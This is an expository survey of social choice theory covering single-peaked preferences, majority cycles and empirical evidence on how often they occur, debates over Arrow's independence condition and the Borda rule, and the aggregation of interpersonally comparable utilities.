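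The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

Suppose five people must choose a budget of 10, 20, 30 or 40, and their favourites are 10, 10, 20, 40 and 40. The median favourite is 20. Against 10, it gets the votes of the person who favours 20 and the two who favour 40, since 10 is further below their favourites. Against 30 or 40, it gets the votes of the person who favours 20 and the two who favour 10. So 20 wins every contest 3–2, although only one person ranks it first.

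The general proof is the same. Let m be the median favourite and x any alternative to its left. Every voter whose favourite is m or lies to the right of m prefers m to x, and these voters are a majority. The same argument applies to alternatives on the right, so m is the Condorcet winner. When ballots are strict, deleting m from every ballot leaves preferences that are still single-peaked, and their median favourite beats all the other remaining alternatives and takes second place. Repeating the process ranks every alternative without a cycle. On this domain pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. It has no dictator, provided the preferences vary enough that no one is always the median voter.

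With an even number of voters, majority rule can violate transitivity even when every ballot is single-peaked. For example, if one voter ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A, both ballots are single-peaked along the order B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so transitivity would require A to tie with C, but both voters prefer C to A. In 1980, Hervé Moulin proposed adding a *phantom voter* whose ballot is fixed in advance and single-peaked along the same order. If the phantom ranks B over C over A, then B beats each of the others 2–1, C beats A 3–0, and the result is B, C, A. If the phantom ranks C over A over B, the result is C, A, B. The rule satisfies IIA because the phantom's ballot never changes, and unanimity because the real voters outnumber the phantom. But the phantom's ballot breaks ties between the real voters, and someone has to choose it before the vote.

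Single-peakedness implies that, of any three alternatives, no voter ranks the one in the middle of the line last. Sen proved in 1966 that a weaker condition, which he called *value restriction*, is enough to prevent majority cycles. It requires voters to agree, about each set of three, that some alternative is never best, never worst or never in between. The three ballots that make up a Condorcet cycle violate it, since each alternative comes first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third.

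Restricting preferences doesn't always prevent majority cycles. If three selfish people divide a pie, we can exclude any profile in which someone prefers a smaller slice, but majority preferences can still cycle among the divisions A = (60, 40, 0), B = (0, 60, 40) and C = (40, 0, 60). The second and third people prefer B to A, the first and third prefer C to B, and the first and second prefer A to C.

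Black's result also fails when alternatives differ in more than one way, as budgets for both schools and roads do. Suppose three voters each have an ideal policy on a two-dimensional map, the three ideals form a triangle, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. No policy is a Condorcet winner, because every policy lies off at least one of the three lines joining pairs of ideals. Moving the policy to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both ideals, so two of the three voters prefer the new policy. Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner in such a space normally requires a special symmetry, in which the ideals away from the winning point are balanced in pairs on opposite sides of it. A small change in one voter's ideal can destroy this symmetry.

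Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 how bad the cycles can be. When no policy beats all the others, a series of majority votes can generally lead from any policy on the map to any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The result assumes that people vote for the nearer policy each time without looking ahead. Under that assumption, whoever controls the agenda has a great deal of power. Responses from a language model are no easier to arrange along a single line than these policies, because they differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else.

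### How often majorities cycle

If three voters independently rank A, B and C at random, with all six strict rankings equally likely, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each win needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so each voter must hold exactly two, and each must lack a different one. The ballots must therefore be ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be assigned to the three voters in six ways. The reverse cycle accounts for the other six profiles.

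With a very large number of voters, the chance of a cycle is about 9%. Two thirds of random voters rank A first or last and so vote the same way in both of A's contests. The other third rank A second and vote differently in them, so A's two margins have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Since both margins approximately follow a bell curve, the chance that A wins both contests is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4%. The same is true of B and C, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2% of the time and a cycle 8.8% of the time. Cycles become more common with more alternatives.

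Real voters do not choose rankings at random, so these figures are a benchmark rather than a prediction. For a long time there was too little evidence to predict how often majority cycles occur in practice, and *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) concluded that the question was still unsettled. The few confirmed examples included one from *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001), which found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

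The largest survey-based study since then, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), found almost no cycles. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Cycles can also occur among alternatives that the winner beats, but only five of the roughly 8,100 sets of three parties or candidates in the data formed one.

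Barbaro and Kurella had to make some assumptions because they reconstructed these rankings rather than taking them from ballots. For instance, they placed a party last if the respondent had not rated it. Filling the gaps with median ratings instead sometimes changed the winner but hardly affected the number of cycles.

Close results do not make cycles likely either. Among 938 survey respondents in the 2017 Dutch election, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But a respondent favours both reversals only by ranking the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and just 50 did. Most people rank parties roughly by ideological distance, so they seldom put a centrist party last. About 80% of the respondents had single-peaked preferences over these three parties.

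Barbaro and Kurella also found that voters' ratings in most elections took two or three dimensions to describe. Cycles were still rare. This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, because the theorem assumes that every point in the space is an available alternative, while an election offers voters a handful of parties.

Data from actual ballots vary more. All but two of the 538 US ranked-choice elections covered by *BallotRank* (2026) had a Condorcet winner, compared with only 73.6% of the 22,309 polls it examines from a free online voting service. Many online polls are small, and some of those without a Condorcet winner may have had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. Its collection includes unusual "elections" such as Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities. In 86% of them one alternative beat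 all the others, and in another 8% some alternative was unbeaten but had at least one tie. In the remaining 6% every alternative lost to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Among the city rankings that share was 35%. How often cycles occur thus depends heavily on what people are ranking, and the figures for national elections need not hold for annotators who compare AI responses.

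### Deliberation and single-peaked preferences

One theory is that discussion can produce single-peaked preferences, which prevent cycles, by leading people to see a question in the same terms even if they still disagree about the answer. People who discuss energy policy may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. Once they all place the options in the order coal, gas, wind, each can choose a favourite and rank the rest by their distance from it.

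List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues in Texas, Connecticut, Australia and Britain. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, and question panels of experts or policy makers. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

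The study measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order. With strict rankings, this share cannot fall below 2/3 for three alternatives, 1/3 for four or 2/15 for five. The measured share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. The largest increase, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, where the four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing. On average, participants did not agree more about which option was best, and the study's index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues.

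Every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussion, so there was no cycle for deliberation to remove. The evidence that deliberation protects against cycles is indirect. Among a million random profiles that List and colleagues generated, those with a larger share of single-peaked rankings were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

Before-and-after comparisons also cannot rule out that something other than the weekend changed people's minds. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in the New Haven poll that addressed this. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In each group, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came during the period when that group discussed it.

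The effect was absent on issues that had already received a lot of public attention. The average change was +0.141 for the seven least prominent issues and −0.006 for the three most prominent, which were the airport, the British monarchy and the Australian head of state. The effect also depended on what people learned. In the Australian poll, the share with single-peaked preferences rose from 79% to 88% among participants who knew the most by the end, and fell from 86% to 68% among the rest.

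## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the case for Borda

A group must give up IIA if it wants a full ranking for every profile, rejects dictatorship, and never overrules a unanimous preference. The Borda rule violates IIA but meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Whether giving up IIA is worthwhile depends on what IIA requires, and people use the name for several different conditions.

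### Conditions that share a name

Arrow's condition keeps the set of alternatives fixed and compares profiles in which each voter's ranking of x against y stays the same. It does not cover adding or removing an alternative.

Arrow originally stated independence of irrelevant alternatives as a condition on choices from a set of available alternatives. His version is equivalent to the modern one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every pair of alternatives is one such set.

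Another condition requires that if we delete an alternative from every ballot and count again, the order of the others stays the same. This implies IIA, because if we delete everything except x and y, any two profiles that agree about x and y become identical. The converse is false. Suppose person 1 dictates when there are three alternatives and person 2 dictates when there are two. Both rules satisfy IIA, but deleting an alternative can reverse the order of the remaining two.

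A condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 is also called IIA, but it describes how one person chooses. Under Luce's condition, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y does not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee must still do so when juice is added to the menu. Luce's condition involves no aggregation, so a group's rule can satisfy Arrow's condition whether or not the group's members satisfy Luce's.

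IIA also allows a rule to depend on more than preferences. The encyclopedia gives the example of a transfer of money from Peter, who is rich, to Paul, who is poor. In a second case, the transfer again goes from Peter to Paul, but Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, but IIA lets a rule approve the first and reject the second because they involve different pairs of alternatives. A stronger condition, *strong neutrality*, would require the same verdict in both cases.

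### Why Borda violates IIA

In the five-voter example, Borda's order of A and B reverses when the two voters who rank B over C over A move C to last place. The order changes because a ballot's effect on the contest between A and B depends on how many places apart they are. The other three voters each put A one place above B, which gives A an advantage of 3 points. Before the move, the two voters put B two places above A, which gives B an advantage of 4. After it, B is only one place above A on their ballots, and B's advantage falls to 2.

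### Arrow's arguments for the condition

Arrow motivated IIA with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But only the set of available candidates changes in this example, not the voters' preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

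Suppose C dies in the five-voter example. The group can remove C from the collective ranking B, A, C, which leaves B the winner, or delete C from the ballots and recount, which makes A the winner by 3–2. Both methods keep C out of office, so C's death does not settle which is right. B's supporters could reasonably say that ranking C above A still shows something about their opinion of A. The example supports IIA only if we already think this information should not count.

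In 1963 Arrow added an argument from observability. He thought that we could ideally observe everyone's preferences among the available alternatives, but that we cannot observe preferences for alternatives society cannot have. This may be a good reason to ignore unavailable alternatives, but IIA goes much further. It requires a rule that compares two alternatives to ignore all the others, even the available ones.

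Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that defenders of IIA equivocate about what is irrelevant. The encyclopedia illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election. To compare George W. Bush with Al Gore, we do not need to know what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But IIA also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, even though those opinions were as observable as any others.

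### Vote splitting and manipulation

The most persuasive argument for IIA is that it prevents vote splitting, which Maskin, in *A Modified Version of Arrow's IIA Condition*, presents as its main appeal. In a later paper, Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based loosely on the 2016 Republican primaries:

- 40% rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio.
- 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump.
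- 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio.

Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters move Rubio to last place and leave the other two in the same order, Kasich wins with 60% of first places. No voter has changed their ranking of Kasich against Trump, so IIA rules out plurality. But IIA also forbids changes in the result that have nothing to do with vote splitting. In the five-voter example, C has no first places before or after the ballots change, so C cannot have taken any from A or B.

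Some theorists defend IIA because it limits strategic voting. Iain McLean wrote, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability". If the two voters in the five-voter example honestly rank B over A over C, A wins the Borda count by 8 to 7, but they can make B win by pretending to prefer C to A. This is a serious objection to using Borda where voters have a reason to lie, but not to using the extra information when the ballots are honest.

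### Fairness and weak independence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marc Fleurbaey's objection to IIA, which comes from the division of goods rather than from voting. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's share. In state S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. In state T, Ann has one more apple and one more orange than in S, and Bob has one fewer of each. Both always want more fruit, so Ann prefers T to S and Bob prefers S to T.

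Suppose first that Ann and Bob both consider the two baskets in S equally good. Then S is envy-free, while in T Bob envies Ann. Suppose instead that they both consider the two baskets in T equally good. Then T is envy-free, while in S Ann envies Bob. A rule that favours envy-free allocations will rank S above T in the first case and T above S in the second. IIA forbids this, because Ann and Bob each rank S against T the same way in both cases. To identify envy, the rule must also use how they compare each state with the state that results from swapping their baskets.

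Fleurbaey recommends *weak independence*, a condition he attributes to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner. Under this condition, the collective ranking of x and y may depend on how people rank those two and on which other options each person considers exactly as good as x or y. In the fruit example, the state with the baskets swapped is one of these options.

Weak independence is useful for dividing goods, where people are indifferent between many baskets. It does not help with ballots that have no ties. On those ballots no other option is ranked equal to x, so weak independence is the same as IIA, and Arrow's proof again shows that one person dictates the result on every profile without ties. Borda violates both conditions in the five-voter example.

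### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin proposes a different relaxation, *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives* (MIIA). The collective ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if every voter:

- ranks x against y the same way in both; and
- puts the same number of other alternatives between x and y in both.

IIA is the same requirement without the second clause. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests calling the full requirement "middle IIA". It may not be new, since according to *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022), Maskin rediscovered an older condition and gave it a new name and motivation.

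MIIA permits the reversal in the five-voter example because C is between B and A on two ballots before the change and on none afterwards. Borda satisfies MIIA because the number of alternatives between x and y on a ballot determines how many points apart they are.

MIIA still rules out plurality in the Trump example. Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump on the ballots that change, so the order of Kasich and Trump in the result must not change. Maskin concludes that MIIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but his conclusion depends on how he defines them. He treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, and a spoiler as one who changes the winner by moving from last place to first on some ballots. Such a candidate is never between the other two, before or after the move, so MIIA applies.

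A candidate who moves from last place to second on some ballots can still change the winner. If all five voters in our example rank C last, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two voters who prefer B then raise C above A, B wins by 7 to 6. C is not a spoiler by Maskin's definition, because nobody ranks C first, but A would have won if C had not run.

### Rank gaps and strength of preference

Maskin argues for MIIA on the grounds that an alternative ranked between x and y is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. An observer who knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z in advance would consider every assignment of a voter's three utilities to them equally likely. If the utilities are r, t and s, from highest to lowest, the difference between x and y is r − s for a voter who ranks x over z over y, but only r − t for one who ranks x over y over z. The expected difference is therefore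 larger when z is in the middle. For example, if the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is 1/2 with z in the middle and 1/4 otherwise.

This is the only such inference we can make without knowing more about the distribution of utilities. In particular, we cannot tell whether a voter's first choice is further above their second than the second is above the third. Borda assumed that these steps were equal, but they need not be, even on average. If most options are mediocre and a few are excellent, the first step tends to be larger than the second, and for exponentially distributed utilities it is twice as large on average. Borda also assumed that a given place on the ballot is worth the same whichever voter assigns it, because all voters are equal (translation on a Mathematical Association of America page).

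The inference also fails when we know that some alternatives resemble each other. Replacing C with five near-copies in the five-voter example would increase B's lead over A from 1 point to 9, although no voter would feel more strongly about A or B. Clone independence, a standard axiom, addresses this problem. Maskin replies that people should choose a rule before they know which alternatives it will apply to. That is a reasonable defence of a permanent constitution, but a weaker defence of a rule for settings where near-copies are common.

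Other critics, including the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, reject the use of intensity altogether. They argue that nobody can observe how strong a preference is, so any claim about it rests on a value judgment. Borda scores have the same problem, because two voters can submit the same ballot even if one cares a great deal and the other is almost indifferent.

### The theorem

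Maskin proves that a rule satisfies MIIA and six other conditions if and only if it is the Borda rule. He assumes a continuum of voters, each with a strict ranking, so a profile gives the share of the population that holds each ranking. The table lists each condition with a rule that violates only that condition.

| Condition | Requirement | Rule that violates only this |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule ranks the alternatives for every profile of strict rankings | Pairwise majority |
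| MIIA | As above | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | If voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same | Borda with extra weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | If we rename the alternatives on every ballot, the result changes only in the names | Borda with bonus points for one alternative |
| Positive responsiveness | If x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the result; if voters switch from y to x, a tie between them becomes a win for x | All alternatives always tie |
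| Ranking consistency | If separate groups each produce the same ranking without ties, its top alternative is also top for all the groups combined | A rule that Gabriel Gendler devised for three alternatives |
| Continuity | If x ranks at least as high as y on profiles arbitrarily close to a given one, it also does so on that profile | Borda with a different result on certain tied profiles |

Unanimity and non-dictatorship are not on the list because they follow from the other conditions. Maskin's version of positive responsiveness applies only when every voter ranks x or y first, so runoff voting satisfies it even though a candidate can lose under it by gaining support. But with MIIA, the condition extends to all profiles, because we can move x, y and everything between them to the top of each ballot without changing the number of alternatives between them.

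The main idea of the proof comes from the Condorcet cycle. Suppose a third of the voters rank x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y. Anonymity and neutrality force all three alternatives to tie. Two thirds of the voters put x one place above y, and one third put y two places above x. By MIIA, x and y must tie whenever the voters divide in these proportions, even if some of them move z from top to bottom. By positive responsiveness, x wins if more than two thirds of the voters put x one place above y and the rest put y two places above x, and y wins if fewer do, which is exactly how Borda ranks the two.

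The same approach works for all profiles with three alternatives. The simplest Borda ties between x and y are:

- Two thirds of the voters put x one place above y, and one third put y two places above x.
- The same, with x and y exchanged.
- Half put x one place above y, and half put y one place above x.
- Half put x two places above y, and half put y two places above x.

Symmetry and MIIA force a tie in each case. Every other Borda tie between x and y is a mixture of these four, apart from changes in the position of z that MIIA allows us to ignore. Ranking consistency applies only to strict rankings, so to prove that the mixtures are ties too, Maskin first changes each of the four profiles slightly so that each gives the ranking x, y, z. Ranking consistency then ranks x first in the mixture. Similar changes in the other direction rank y first. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies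 a tie between x and y. The rule therefore ties x and y whenever Borda does, and positive responsiveness makes it agree with Borda everywhere else. Maskin extends the result to more alternatives by induction.

The proof also shows why one voter who ranks A two places above B cancels two voters who each rank B one place above A. This two-to-one ratio comes from treating voters and alternatives symmetrically in a cycle. It is not stated in any axiom or based on evidence about how people feel.

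### How much of the theorem depends on its axioms

With three alternatives, ranking consistency is essential. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and a form of positive responsiveness but are far from Borda. Maskin gives the formula for one of Gendler's rules. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of voters who put x one and two places above y, and q₁ and q₂ the shares who put y one and two places above x. The rule ranks x above y when

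(6 + p₂ + q₁)(2p₂ − q₁) + (6 + p₁ + q₂)(p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

Suppose 5/12 of the voters rank x over z over y, 4/12 put y one place above x, and 3/12 rank y over z over x. Borda ties x and y, since 5 × 2 equals 4 × 1 + 3 × 2. But the formula gives 0.25, so Gendler's rule ranks x higher.

These alternatives to Borda disappear once there are four or more options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that, for a finite electorate, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: Borda, Borda in reverse, and a permanent tie. Adding unanimity leaves only Borda. This is stronger than Maskin's theorem because it needs neither ranking consistency nor continuity, so MIIA accounts for most of the result. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's characterisation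 to finite electorates by replacing continuity with an axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the result.

People who accept MIIA therefore have a very strong case for Borda. But MIIA is only one way to weaken IIA. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose another, *Coherent IIA*, in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*. They prove that, together with five widely satisfied axioms, it singles out a method based on pairwise majorities. Under this method, x defeats y if a majority prefers x to y, unless that majority is the smallest in some cycle. The five-voter example has no cycle, so A defeats B by 3–2 and wins, while Borda elects B.

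The old disagreement between Condorcet and Borda thus reappears as a disagreement about how to weaken IIA. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Risse argues that the mathematician Donald Saari's case for Borda fails, but doubts that either side's arguments would convince the other.

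## Adding information about strength of preference

The Borda rule treats the number of alternatives between x and y on a ballot as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. A more direct approach is to give each alternative a *utility* for each person, a number that represents how good it is for them, and then add up the numbers. This avoids Arrow's theorem only if we can compare one person's numbers with another's.

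### Why Arrow admitted only rankings

Arrow thought that we could not compare strength of preference between people, and wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins. Rankings were enough to explain what people buy, since a shopper who ranks baskets of goods makes the same choices whatever numbers we use to represent that ranking.

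The restriction to rankings is easier to defend for elections than for judgments about welfare. A ballot may not be able to collect much more than a ranking, but a government comparing two tax policies also knows something about how well off people are.

### Sen's framework

In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function Wᵢ, which assigns a number to every alternative. An aggregation rule then turns a list of utility functions into a collective ranking.

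Numerical utilities can appear to contain more information than we have. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Sen therefore specified which changes to the utilities preserve all the real information in them, and required the collective ranking to stay the same after any such change. For example, if the only real information is each person's own ranking, we can replace each Wᵢ with φᵢ(Wᵢ), where φᵢ is any increasing function and may differ from person to person. This is Arrow's assumption in Sen's terms. A rule can use more information if we allow fewer of these changes.

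The table lists the main cases, most of them as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them. The multipliers aᵢ and a are positive, and a letter without the subscript i stands for the same number or function for everyone.

| Assumption about utility | Changes that must not affect the result | What we can compare between people | Rule that becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | φᵢ(Wᵢ) | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
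| Cardinal, not comparable | aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | φ(Wᵢ) | Who is better off | Leximin |
| Cardinal, comparable units | aWᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses | Sum of utilities |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | aWᵢ + b | Levels, gains and losses | Leximin or the sum |
| Ordinal, with a fixed zero | φᵢ(Wᵢ), where φᵢ(0) = 0 | Who is above or below zero | Fewest people below zero, with one person's ranking to break ties |
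| Ratio scale, not comparable | aᵢWᵢ | Percentage gains and losses | Product of utilities, if all are positive |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | aWᵢ | All of the above | Sum of the square roots of utilities, if none is negative |

The last rule is *prioritarian*: it gives more weight to a gain for someone who is badly off.

Which assumption is reasonable depends on what utility measures. Pleasure is hard to compare because each of us feels only our own. If utility measures the satisfaction of desires, we could give everyone's favourite alternative the same high value and everyone's least favourite the same low one. But then a person who is content with cheap food counts as no better off than one who is content only with caviar, which is not obviously fair. Income and other resources are easier to compare, though they measure something different.

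### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Utility is *cardinal* when the relative sizes of a person's own gains and losses are meaningful. Suppose person 1 has utilities of 1 for x and 0 for y, and person 2 has 0 for x and 0.6 for y. Then x has the higher total, by 1 to 0.6. If we double person 2's scale, y's total rises to 1.2 and is now higher than x's. When utilities are not comparable between people, neither scale is more correct, so the totals do not settle which option is better.

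Sen proved that no rule satisfies all of unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity, IIA and non-dictatorship when there are at least three alternatives and cardinal utilities are not comparable between people. IIA here means that the collective ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for those two.

The proof compares two profiles where each person ranks x and y the same way in both. We can always turn a person's utilities for x and y in the first profile into those in the second by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, 0 and 0.6 become 5 and 8 if we multiply by 5 and add 5. These changes must not affect the collective ranking, and afterwards everyone's utilities for x and y match in the two profiles, so by IIA the collective ranking of that pair is the same in both. It therefore depends only on how each person ranks x and y, and Arrow's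 theorem applies.

With cardinal utilities, we could know that someone's gain from y to x is twice their gain from z to y, but IIA prevents us from using this information to rank x and y because it involves a third alternative. One way around the theorem is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add them. The result no longer depends on the original scales, but it violates IIA because a change in someone's utility for z can change the rescaled gap between x and y.

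### Sums, products and the worst-off

If utilities can be compared between people, several rules meet all of Arrow's conditions. The *utilitarian* rule ranks alternatives by the sum of everyone's utilities. *Leximin* ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the utility of the second worst-off, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a version of leximin, though he applied it to basic goods such as income and opportunities rather than to utility. *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks alternatives by the product of everyone's utilities.

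These rules can select three different winners from three alternatives:

| Alternative | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Product | Lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |
| z | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |

The sum selects x because it doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. Leximin selects y, and would even if x gave person 1 a utility of a million. The product selects z because it depends on percentage changes, and moving from x to z lowers person 1's utility by 30% but triples person 2's.

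Each result depends on different information. If we add 10 to all of person 2's utilities, the sum still selects x, but the product and leximin switch to x. If we double person 2's utilities, the product still selects z, but the sum and leximin switch to z. If we apply the same increasing transformation to both people's utilities, leximin always keeps y, but the sum can change. For example, it switches to z when we replace every utility with its square root.

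Ranking options by the product of people's utilities requires a meaningful zero. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each person gets if the parties fail to agree, so utility measures the gain from an agreement. Without a natural zero, someone has to choose one, and that choice can determine which option wins.

### Axioms for the three rules

All three rules satisfy IIA, anonymity and the *strong Pareto* principle, which ranks x above y if x is better for someone and worse for nobody. One further axiom is enough to single out each rule on its domain:

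- *The sum*: adding a different constant to each person's utilities does not change the collective ranking.
- *The product*: multiplying each person's utilities by a different positive number does not change the collective ranking. All utilities must be positive.
- *Leximin*: if x and y differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both, then x ranks at least as high as y whenever the worse-off person prefers x. This axiom is called Hammond equity.

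The first axiom leads to the sum because it makes alternatives with equal totals rank equally. For example, utilities of (7, 3) and (4, 6) have the same total. The axiom lets us subtract 4 from both of person 1's utilities and 3 from both of person 2's without changing the ranking, which leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). Anonymity requires us to rank these equally, so the original two must rank equally too. A similar argument works for any two alternatives with equal totals, and strong Pareto then puts an alternative with a larger total above one with a smaller total. For the product, we divide instead of subtracting, so (8, 1) and (4, 2) become (2, 1) and (1, 2).

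Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, when utilities are fully comparable, a short list of axioms allows only leximin and rules that rank alternatives by total utility, which may differ only in how they treat ties. They assumed unrestricted domain, social ordering, IIA, anonymity and strong Pareto, and also that people who are indifferent among all the alternatives do not affect the ranking and that the best-off person does not always get their way. These axioms do not settle the moral choice between caring only about totals and giving absolute priority to the worst-off.

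Rough comparisons of utility between people can be enough to rank options. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases between full comparability and none. In the two-person example with utilities of 1 and 0.6, x has the larger sum if a unit of person 2's utility is worth less than 5/3 as much as a unit of person 1's. If we are confident that it is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much, we can conclude that x is better without knowing the exact figure. If the plausible range includes 5/3, we can't determine how x and y rank.

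Rankings alone do not provide even this much information. Computer scientists call the resulting worst-case loss of total utility *distortion*.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi arrived at a weighted sum of utilities in 1955 by considering risk. His theorem concerns lotteries, such as an even chance of x or y, and has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then assign utilities to the alternatives so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
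- The collective preference also satisfies these axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preference is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, collective utility depends only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. An even chance of two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and the collective utility must also be the average of its two values. The same holds for unequal chances, with weighted averages. A function that always preserves averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. A stronger Pareto assumption makes every weight positive. The theorem does not determine the weights, so we still have to compare different people's utilities to choose them.

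The main objection, which Sen raised and John Weymark later developed, is that these utilities represent choices under risk and need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose we can measure welfare directly, and two cautious people choose among lotteries by the expected square root of their welfare. Alternative x gives them 100 and 0, while y gives each of them 36. Total welfare is 100 in x and 72 in y, but the sum of the square roots is 10 in x and 12 in y. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, we add the square roots and choose y, so the theorem does not support maximising total welfare. Harsanyi could reply that choices under risk are good evidence of how much people care about outcomes, but those choices also reflect their attitudes to risk.

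Peter Diamond criticised the second assumption in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to an indivisible item, and it is equally good for either to have it. Expected utility theory then ranks tossing a coin no higher than giving the item to one of them, although the coin toss seems fairer.

### Welfarism

All these rules are *welfarist*, because they judge alternatives only by how good they are for each person. The strong neutrality axiom expresses this. If people's preferences or utilities for x and y in one profile match those for z and w in another, the collective ranking of x and y in the first must match that of z and w in the second.

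With rankings alone, strong neutrality has absurd consequences. In the earlier example of Peter and Paul, it forbids us to approve a transfer from rich to poor unless we also approve one from poor to rich. Paul Samuelson wrote of a similar case, "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement." His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involved redistributing chocolate. If Peter has 100 chocolates and Paul has none, we may want to move one to Paul. But every further transfer to Paul produces the same pattern of preferences, so neutrality requires us to continue until he has all 100.

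Comparable utilities remove this difficulty. If the rich person has a utility of 9 and the poor person 1, the two transfers involve different numbers, and leximin can approve the first and reject the second. Sen's deeper objection was that facts other than utility can matter morally, such as people's rights and their motives for wanting something. A tax and an assault could cause the same loss to one person and the same gain to another, and a welfarist rule would have to judge them alike. Sen thought even unanimity could be too demanding for this reason, and he proved that it can conflict with letting individuals decide private matters for themselves.

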